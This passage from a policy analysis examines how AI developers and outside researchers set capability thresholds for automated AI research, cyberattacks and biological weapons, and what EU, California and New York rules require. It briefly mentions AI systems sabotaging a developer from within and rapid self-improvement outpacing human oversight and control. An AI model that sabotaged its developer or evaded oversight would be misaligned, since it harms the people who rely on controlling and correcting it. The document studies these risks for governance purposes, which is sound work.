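The threshold for replacing staff also rose over this period, from one entry-level researcher to the whole research workforce. In 2025 Anthropic associated the entry-level threshold mainly with AI systems sabotaging the company from within. Anthropic now has a separate threshold for sabotage, which may be why it no longer needs the entry-level one. It acknowledges it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

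### Why not half, or twice?

Anthropic doesn't explain the factor of 5 in its policy. One possible reason for it is that the cost of running a given model tends to fall, so a model too expensive to replace researchers today may soon be cheap enough. If costs fell tenfold a year, for example, a model that costs five times as much as a researcher would cost the same as one in about eight months. A limit of 2.5× would give about five months' notice, and one of 10× a full year. Anthropic could therefore derive the factor from how much notice it needs, but it would have to publish that figure and its cost forecast.

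Halving a threshold of "double" the rate of progress would leave no acceleration, so the realistic alternatives are figures like 1.5× or 3×. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, offers a way to compare them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She points out that if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress requires researchers to work four times as fast, and tripling it requires them to work nine times as fast.

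The table applies her rule to the figures in Anthropic's illustration.

| Overall rate of progress | Yearly gain in effective scale | Part from algorithms | Speed-up in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 3-fold | None |
| 1.5× | 27-fold | 9-fold | 4× |
| 2× | 81-fold | 27-fold | 9× |
| 3× | 729-fold | 243-fold | 25× |
| 5× | About 59,000-fold | About 20,000-fold | 81× |

Cotra's own estimate for a doubling is about 10×, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible. If she is roughly right, Anthropic's threshold comes well after AI has transformed the work of its staff, and OpenAI's fivefold limit comes much later still. A threshold of 1.5× would arguably be a better early warning. Anthropic might prefer 2× because smaller changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but it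 doesn't make that argument in the policy.

OpenAI does give a reason for having two tiers. It considers High a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and by then it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. This is a sensible reason for an earlier tier, but how much earlier it should be depends on how long those preparations take, which OpenAI doesn't estimate in the framework. Without an estimate, nobody can tell whether a threshold of one assistant per researcher leaves enough time or should have been lower.

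### Keeping up

The best argument for these thresholds is that oversight and safeguards have to keep up with capabilities. OpenAI fears that a major acceleration would produce new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI system, faster than its current oversight could identify and deal with them. Anterola and colleagues add that existing defences against misuse may have difficulty keeping up with newer models, which might also be harder to understand. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that participants in an expert workshop broadly agreed on how such risks might emerge and proposed two thresholds backed by threat models.

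This argument could produce a number. Suppose a developer needs six months to discover a new danger and strengthen its safeguards, and decides that models may advance by at most one year's worth of normal progress in that time. The fastest acceptable rate is then 12 ÷ 6, or twice the normal rate. If the developer can respond in three months, it can accept four times the normal rate. If it needs a year, it can accept only the normal rate. These figures are invented, but they show that a limit of 2× or 5× implies an assumption about how quickly a company can respond. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states a response time alongside its threshold.

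### Looking for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues calculated expected harm for misuse but abandoned that method for automated AI research. They judged that nobody can yet model how automated AI research could lead to harm, because it has no historical precedent. Instead, they looked for a minimum that all three companies had implicitly accepted, and settled on AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

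They took the multiple from OpenAI and chose three months because that makes OpenAI's threshold comparable with Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's threshold, doubling the rate of progress for a year yields one extra year of progress. Under OpenAI's, five times the normal rate for three months yields (5 − 1) × 3/12, which is also one extra year. The comparison assumes that the two companies' baselines are the same and that OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, the extra progress is two years.

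Their procedure has three steps.

1. Measure progress. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. New benchmarks can join the index as models master the old ones.
2. Fit a baseline trend to a company's scores over a fixed period, such as 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. If the period moved forward, a steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and might never register as a break.
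3. Test for a break. They take the gain in score between a company's latest leading model and an earlier one released at least three months before, divide it by the time between them, and compare the result with the baseline.

They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above a model released 134 days earlier, which is a rate of about 44 points a year. The baseline rate, from two earlier Claude models, was about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.66 times as fast as the baseline, well below the threshold of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross that threshold.

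The same result is above Anthropic's 2× threshold, but the increase lasted less than five months, and the result doesn't show that AI caused it. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking the cause against AI research benchmarks and changes in computing power. They also argue that an acceleration could justify extra safety measures even if its cause is unknown, because it would bring other risks closer.

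The procedure needs only scores and release dates, which outsiders can often get, but it detects a break late. A model's score reflects research done before the model existed, and a company may use the model internally for some time before releasing it. Suppose a company releases models in months 0, 6 and 9, and its progress jumps to five times the normal rate in month 3. The month 6 release shows an average of only three times the normal rate, so the procedure doesn't detect the jump until month 9. By then the company has made 30 months' worth of normal progress in the six months since the jump.

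A steady fourfold acceleration would never reach the fivefold threshold, though it would add three extra years of progress every year. Anterola and colleagues accept that their threshold is conservative and offer it as a minimum that every company should be willing to adopt. The threshold makes the companies' promises easier to compare and audit, but the fivefold figure still has no derivation.

### Anthropic's threshold in practice

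In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

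METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed what METR called an "early warning threshold". Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. On July 8, a week before the date METR was assessing, Anthropic had made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic gave a reason for the change, and nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid crossing the threshold, but outsiders should be able to check a revision made when the models were so close to it.

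Thresholds for automated AI research mostly can't be traced to a harm. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of that estimate as roughly 1.3× to 3×. Limits of 1.5×, 2× and 2.5× all fall inside that range, so even a well-derived limit at any of these values wouldn't have settled whether Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Cotra, who hadn't seen the redacted evidence, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the limit.

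On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from an amended prospectus. Anthropic based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Relying on forecasts avoids the delay in Anterola and colleagues' test, but it makes the decision harder to trace because Anthropic didn't state which models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when.

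Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed some of the measurements that outsiders would need: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessors have.

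### Tracing a threshold to a safety requirement

A threshold can be traceable without an estimate of harm if it rests on another stated requirement, as the FAA's rules for emergency exits do. For automated AI research, the requirement could be that a developer is able to find and fix a serious problem before its models advance by more than a set amount.

Developers already have some evidence about how long that takes. Anthropic's biology filters for contractors were off for eleven months, long enough for 22 months' worth of advances at double the normal rate of progress. Zinner reports that Anthropic also admitted in its prospectus that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. A developer could collect such cases, estimate its response time, and set a limit that it adjusts when the estimate changes.

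The threshold still depends partly on an estimate of harm, because someone has to decide how far models may advance before safeguards catch up. A year of progress may be tolerable if the next models will be slightly better programmers, but not if they will be able to design pathogens. A developer could make that judgement without calculating expected deaths, but it would have to state which abilities it expects models to gain before safeguards catch up, and why it can accept those abilities during that time.

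## Has anyone outside the companies derived a threshold from a level of harm?

Outside researchers have produced most parts of a derivation, but nobody has yet derived a test cut-off from an acceptable level of harm. Anterola and colleagues came closest in their July 2026 analysis of cyberattacks. They name a limit on harm, build a risk model and propose a cut-off, but the cut-off doesn't follow from the limit or the model.

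### The cost of cybercrime with and without AI

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime would cost $500 billion a year without AI. They took it from a 2026 study that reviewed 27 earlier estimates and drew on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for worldwide cybersecurity spending. The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations.

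They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from phishing by low-skilled criminals to national-scale operations by states. For each kind, they calculate expected harm (attempts × chance of success × harm per success). They then estimate how many attempts a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add, and how often those would succeed. Their figures for ransomware attacks on large companies are:

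- Without AI: 50,000 attempts × 50% × $4 million = $100 billion a year
- Added by AI: 5,000 attempts × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Across all ten kinds, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is open to the public. That would raise the worldwide cost of cybercrime by about 14%.

To account for how the developer releases the model, Anterola and colleagues also multiply the total by an "exposure scalar", which is the harm possible under that form of release relative to public access.

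| Form of release | Exposure scalar | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Where the table gives a range, the scalar varies with the attacker's skill. For example, vetting stops nearly all petty criminals but fewer of the spies who can pose as a legitimate company.

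They take $1 billion as the acceptable level of harm, a figure from the definition of catastrophic risk in recent California and New York laws. That is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so a developer's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. This result is useful because it turns "adequate safeguards" into something an auditor could measure, such as how often criminals get through identity checks.

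### How much the result depends on guesses

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their inputs, apart from the $500 billion and the model's test results, are their own estimates. They call the exposure scalars "uncited author priors". They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the breakdown isn't independent evidence about any one kind.

The finding about vetted customers is the most fragile. Vetting passes the $1 billion test because the team assumed it excludes almost everyone dangerous. If it let through just over three times as much harm as they assumed, it would fail. The 1.5% target also depends on the baseline cost of cybercrime, rising to about 7% if that cost is $100 billion a year and falling to 0.7% if it is $1 trillion.

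Some of the choices lower the estimate. The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, which assumes that existing criminals would gain nothing from the model. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, AI would add $32 billion a year from those attacks alone, not $12 billion.

Other choices push it up. The model leaves out the help AI gives defenders, although nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where the team thinks defensive AI is most mature. The 60% success rate comes from a simulation in which Mythos Preview completed an attack in six of ten attempts. When the team instead multiplied estimates for each stage of an attack, they got 8.4%. They acknowledge that both figures are estimates of the same quantity but do not resolve the difference.

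The finding that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm still holds despite all of this. Even if the baseline were only $100 billion and defenders' AI canceled all the added harm from common crimes, public access would add more than $3 billion a year.

But it holds mainly because the limit is so low. One billion dollars is 0.2% of the baseline, so the limit allows total cybercrime to rise by a factor of only 1.002. Any technology that made the world's cybercriminals 1% more productive would add $5 billion a year, five times the limit. Nobody could measure a 0.2% change in a total that researchers know only to within a factor of ten.

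### A yearly total against a limit for one incident

The $1 billion limit is low partly because Anterola and colleagues apply a legal figure for damage from a single incident to a full year's damage. Their annual total of $67.9 billion consists mostly of small crimes. They acknowledge this mismatch and describe the $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude reference.

Their inputs also allow an estimate of how often AI would cause an incident that reaches the legal figure of $1 billion. Only two of the ten kinds of attack do more than $1 billion of damage per success: disrupting critical infrastructure and compromising systems on a national scale. For these two, multiplying the extra attempts by their probability of success gives about 0.0026 additional incidents a year, or one every 380 years. These incidents account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion.

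That estimate depends on the team's assumption that the less skilled people AI draws into these attacks will succeed in only 0.1% to 0.2% of attempts, compared with 10% for the groups already making them. If the newcomers also succeeded 10% of the time, AI would add a billion-dollar incident about every seven years. The team rates the assumption as low in importance because it barely affects the yearly total, but it matters more than almost anything else in the model for a limit on single incidents.

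One extra incident every 380 years may be tolerable and one every seven years probably isn't, but the legal figure doesn't include a probability to compare these rates with.

### The cut-off has a different origin

Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. The developer would fix the number of attempts in advance and limit the model to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt.

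The team chose this cut-off because no model before 2026 had completed the simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. The team regards the first completion as a real change in what models can do, and thinks a cut-off between no completions and some is harder to dispute than one at, say, 5%. They write that the justification "does not depend on the dollar calculation" and would hold even if the harm figures changed. The harm model therefore gives a reason to care about the cut-off, but the team didn't derive the cut-off from it.

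A threshold derived from the $1 billion limit would apply to much weaker models. According to the team's own figures, a model that never completes the simulation still adds $49.9 billion a year in harm through other kinds of attack, about 50 times the limit.

A cut-off can be derived if the limit covers only the two kinds of attack in the simulation. Together they add $30 billion a year times the model's completion rate, which reaches $1 billion at a rate of about 3.3%. Ten attempts would be far too few to check this, because a model with a true rate of 3.3% has a 71% chance of failing all ten. A tester would need about 90 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. The actual proposal avoids this problem because it doesn't tie the cut-off to an amount of harm.

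The statistics are also flawed. To stop one lucky run from triggering the rule, the team requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for small samples, but its lower end is above zero whenever there has been at least one success. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%, and one in 1,000 gives about 0.0025%. A single lucky run therefore still triggers the rule.

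That may still be a sensible rule, since a model is unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck. Someone who wanted to guard against a fluke could require the lower end to exceed 5%, which takes at least three successes in ten. Mythos Preview would then cross the threshold, but GPT-5.5 would not. The team would also have to justify choosing 5%, and they wanted to avoid that kind of argument.

The cut-off does make it possible to compare companies. In April 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its High tier and strengthened its safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the simulation, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Under the proposed rule, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards.

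By the time the team published, it was more pressing to decide how to treat models well past this threshold. They sketch higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems, but don't tie either to an amount of harm.

### Asking experts how test scores change the losses

Anterola and colleagues want to replace their own guesses with estimates from expert panels in later versions of their model. SaferAI had already tried this for cyberattacks, using its six-step method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They used threat reports, case studies and expert review to estimate yearly losses without AI. They then asked how the factors behind those losses would change if an AI model could solve progressively harder tasks on two public hacking tests.

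The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave a best guess and a range for every factor and level of difficulty, discussed their reasoning at a workshop, and then gave new estimates. One scenario can require 50 estimates from each expert and take weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the team therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

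In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of late 2025 increased expected losses. Expected losses fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and spying by the most capable states. The team suspects that part of this fall is an artefact. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's. When a small chance of enormous losses accounts for much of an average, narrowing the range lowers the average even if the typical attack is unchanged.

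Both real and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario for small businesses. Their estimates of the chances of success differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times the simulated one. A regulator who relied on the simulated experts could therefore set a much looser cut-off for the same acceptable loss.

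The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they were meant to adjust. Another gave the same answer however hard the task was. The experts differed most about quantities on the hardest tasks, which have quickly become the relevant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve roughly 60% of Cybench, one of the two tests, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had ruled it out because models were solving about 93% of it.

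Murray and colleagues model how a test score relates to an amount of harm, but they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and don't choose an acceptable loss. If a regulator set a maximum acceptable loss, a developer could use the models to find the score at which expected losses exceed it, and critics could dispute particular estimates.

In a related proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. SaferAI's models also use them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI model can run a convincing phishing campaign. A model with this ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and one without it 30% of the time. If the model passes, the analyst's estimate rises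 to 43%, and the network recalculates the expected losses.

This would help with the last step in a derivation, because a test score rarely proves that a model has an ability. The Berkeley team applies the approach to phishing. It offers a way to turn general concerns into indicators that people can measure and monitor, but does not propose a definitive threshold.

### Why the same method gave no figure for biology

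Anterola and colleagues tried to repeat their cyber calculation for biological weapons and concluded that they couldn't. Researchers can eventually use crime surveys and breach reports to correct a wrong estimate for cybercrime. But the team treats the frequency of sophisticated biological attacks as effectively zero, so there are no events to check estimates against, whether of how often people attempt such attacks, how often the attempts succeed or how many people the attacks kill.

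The team also found no suitable test, meaning one that models hadn't mastered, that several organisations had validated, and that covered a whole attack. The closest candidates were Anthropic's trials with human participants, but other groups can't repeat them. Most tests measure knowledge, whereas the main obstacles may be practical skills and access to materials. If a plan has one step that almost always fails, large gains on the other steps hardly change the overall chance of success. The team adds that this reassurance is only temporary, because laboratory automation and better design tools are reducing those obstacles.

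They describe what a threshold would look like but don't set one. It would apply when simulations based on expert estimates showed a large enough increase in the chance of a successful attack, with the gains coming from the steps that now hold attackers back. Their example of a large enough increase is 2×, which they take from one of Anthropic's trials, so even a completed version would start from a company's multiple rather than an acceptable number of deaths.

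### From a laboratory trial to expected deaths

Other researchers have estimated biological risk numerically, with very wide ranges. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti (2025) converts a specific test result into expected deaths. The report covers only individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic, which it defines as one that kills more than 10,000 people.

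The calculation starts with the number of people who have the relevant education and enough money. It multiplies that number by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who wouldn't be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti drew the estimates from case studies, comparisons with other kinds of events, interviews, and a survey of experts and forecasters.

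Righetti then supposes that AI systems have passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, they raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, they help people write attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. The table gives the resulting estimates before any new safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

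| | Baseline | After AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' median chance per year | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' median expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Their agreement with Righetti is somewhat reassuring, although they had read the report before they answered. The figure of 14,000 deaths is the middle of a range that extends much further up than down, so the average would be considerably higher.

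The added 12,000 deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion. Righetti concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm and would probably call for targeted safeguards. That conclusion depends on reading the definition as a yearly limit on expected harm, and OpenAI hasn't said that it is one.

Righetti also starts with a capability and estimates its harm, whereas a derivation would start with a level of harm. Readers can change the assumptions in an online version of the model, so someone with a limit on harm in mind could use it to work back to a threshold. For example, if a regulator would accept another 1,000 expected deaths a year, and deaths rise in proportion to the trial result, the threshold would be a gain of less than one percentage point.

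No realistic trial could detect such a small gain. Righetti estimates that about 1% of these graduates could already do the work. A trial would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.8%. A derived threshold can therefore be too strict to test. A developer would then have to rely on cheaper tests and a large safety margin.

### What experts think a test result means

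Experts can also estimate the risk directly, without a chain of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under 13 scenarios for what AI could do.

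The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five expert teams on SecureBio's virology questions, the test that Anthropic and OpenAI both use. That increase amounts to at least 1,200 extra deaths a year on average. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also guarded their models against misuse and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders, so the experts expected these two measures to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. This somewhat supports the idea that safeguards can offset a dangerous capability. Anterola and colleagues had to use guesses to represent that effect.

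The two capability estimates are hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus is much closer to a catastrophe than a high score on written questions, yet the experts associated it with slightly less risk. They may have taken the score as a sign that AI would be powerful in many other ways. If so, the 1.5% is their estimate of the risk in a world where AI gets that score, and a company that used it to set a cut-off would be mistaking it for the harm caused by the tested ability.

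Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Either the risk had risen about fivefold unnoticed, or the test was a weaker sign of danger than the experts believed.

A later experiment suggests that the experts had overestimated how much models could help beginners. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome.

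| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, which is a reason to be cautious about any derivation that depends on expert estimates. However, the trial was too small to settle much. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, which is compatible with a true uplift of more than 2×. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025.

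Most forecasters didn't treat the result as decisive either. Of the 65 who answered again after learning it, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also considered other possible results. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, an uplift of 5×, the median risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Anthropic's multiples lack this kind of conversion from uplift to risk. This one can't simply be applied to them, because Anthropic measured marks on written plans and this trial measured laboratory work.

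Righetti's conversion is steeper. In that model, the share of graduates who could make a virus rises elevenfold, and the annual risk rises about sevenfold. In both conversions, the risk grows by a smaller multiple than the measured uplift. Much of the difference between them may come from their other assumptions. Righetti's scenario includes help with planning and assumes that people without PhDs become twice as likely to try, and a trial of laboratory skills would measure neither of these.

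### Which links each attempt supplies

| Attempt | Acceptable harm | Threat model | Risk model | Capability threshold | Test cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterola and colleagues, cyberattacks | Borrowed from law and applied to a yearly total | Ten kinds of attack | Complete, mostly their own estimates | Set independently of the risk model | Any full completion of the simulation |
| Anterola and colleagues, biology | None | Outlined | Structure without final estimates | Described but not usable yet | None |
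| Murray and colleagues | None | Nine scenarios | Complete, with human estimates of AI's effect for one scenario | None | Scores linked to losses, no cut-off chosen |
| *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* | None | Phishing | A method and a case study | None | None |
| Righetti | Borrowed from OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Small groups trying to start an epidemic | Complete, with wide ranges | Chosen first, then converted into harm | A gain of 10 percentage points in a trial, plus satisfactory plans |
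| Forecasting Research Institute | None | Any epidemic that people cause | Direct forecasts without steps | 13 hypothetical scenarios | Some scenarios use test scores |
| Parry and colleagues | None | Any major outbreak that people cause | Direct forecasts without steps | None | Trial results linked to risk, no cut-off chosen |

Only two of the attempts have an entry in the first column, and both use a figure that someone else wrote for another purpose. Better data could improve the other columns but wouldn't fill the first.

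## Does the law require developers to show how thresholds were set?

The most relevant rules are those of the European Union, California and New York. None of them requires a developer to derive its capability thresholds from an acceptable level of harm. The EU comes closest, because companies that sign its code of practice must justify their thresholds. California requires developers only to describe theirs, and New York will require the same from January 2027.

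A developer might promise stronger safeguards once a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. It describes this threshold by publishing the promise and explaining how it tests for the ability. It justifies the threshold by adding a reason, such as that more people could then attempt an attack. To derive the threshold, it would have to show why the risk it accepts puts the limit at "meaningful" help rather than at a lower or higher level.

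### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other appropriate ways.

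A signatory must write a safety framework that includes "a description and justification" of its criteria for accepting a risk, including its tiers. Measure 4.1 of the Code gives the details. For each systemic risk, the signatory must:

- define tiers in terms of what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that its model hasn't reached
- describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable
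- justify how using them in this way "ensures" that those risks are acceptable
- apply a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that underestimate it, and safeguards that fail

A company may use other criteria for risks that don't suit tiers, but it must use tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Other measures require signatories to develop scenarios for each risk, model it, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. These are most of the steps in a derivation, but the Code doesn't require signatories to connect them. A company doesn't have to place a tier at the point where its risk estimate passes an acceptable level, or state that level as a number. It can also express its estimates in words, such as "moderate", which the Code gives as an example. A company could therefore model a risk, call the result moderate,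 decide that moderate is acceptable, and choose its tiers separately.

The word "ensures" supports a stricter reading. A company can hardly show that its tiers ensure an acceptable risk unless it has some idea of what risk is acceptable and why models just below each tier are safe enough. Signatories are also supposed to interpret their commitments in light of the Code's purpose. But the Code expressly permits qualitative estimates. The European Commission could probably require a company to explain, with reasons, how much risk it accepts, but it would struggle to require a calculation.

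Under the Code's final text, companies define tiers based on capabilities and decide whether to include risk estimates in them. Summaries can make the Code sound more demanding than this. The Future of Life Institute, for example, paraphrases Measure 4.1 as requiring measurable thresholds "for acceptable systemic risk", which would be risk thresholds.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk. It sees the main protection as the requirement to fix their criteria in advance, which prevents them from adjusting the criteria just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also treats the tiers as a commitment made in advance. But a company can revise its framework if it logs how and why it did so, and a new signatory may finalise its first framework as late as two weeks before putting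 a model on the market. The log may be more useful than the deadline, since it would show whether a company changed a tier because the evidence had changed.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a framework that "describes how" they approach several matters, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

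The law requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders don't have to guess why a threshold changed. A company doesn't have to give reasons when it first sets a threshold. If it volunteers them, it can't invent them, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

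New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she signed the amendments in March 2026 and they take effect on January 1, 2027. They bring the act into line with California's law, often word for word. One difference is that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds. That might oblige a company to name its tests and cut-offs, but the company would still only have to describe them, not show how it set them.

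New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a compliant framework and failing to follow it. These fines give companies a reason to keep thresholds vague, because a prosecutor can more easily prove that a model passed a stated score than that it gave "meaningful" help. A company that published a full derivation would also expose more statements to challenge. The good-faith exception reduces that risk, but a cautious lawyer might still advise publishing less.

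Both states define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's older definitions, this definition specifies a severity but not a probability.

The definition also sets part of the baseline for judging what a model adds. It excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model adds nothing. The laws don't specify whether a web page written by a chatbot counts as another source, which will matter more as such pages spread.

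### Who sees the reasons

| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describe and justify | Describe | Describe in detail |
| Changes to the framework | Log of how and why | Published justification | Published justification |
| Sent to the regulator | Full framework and a report on each model | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use |
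| Shown to the public | Summaries, where necessary for managing risk | Framework with permitted redactions, and summaries of risk assessments | Framework with permitted redactions, and summaries of risk assessments |

Signatories to the Code must give the EU's AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it. For each model, they must also send a report containing "a detailed justification" for accepting the risks, the results of their risk modelling, their assumptions about how people will use the model, and the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. They may redact this report only where national security law requires it.

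The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore be able to trace a threshold that the public can't. The Code's commitments bind the companies, so it doesn't require the AI Office to publish its conclusions about whether a justification is sound.

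The public sees more of the framework in California and New York, although the laws there require it to contain less. Developers may redact it to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe the kind of information removed and why. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but neither law requires them to send it to the state routinely.

### OpenAI's second set of tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* introduced a set of tiers for regulators. It is both the company's published framework under California's law and the public summary of a fuller framework for the EU. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

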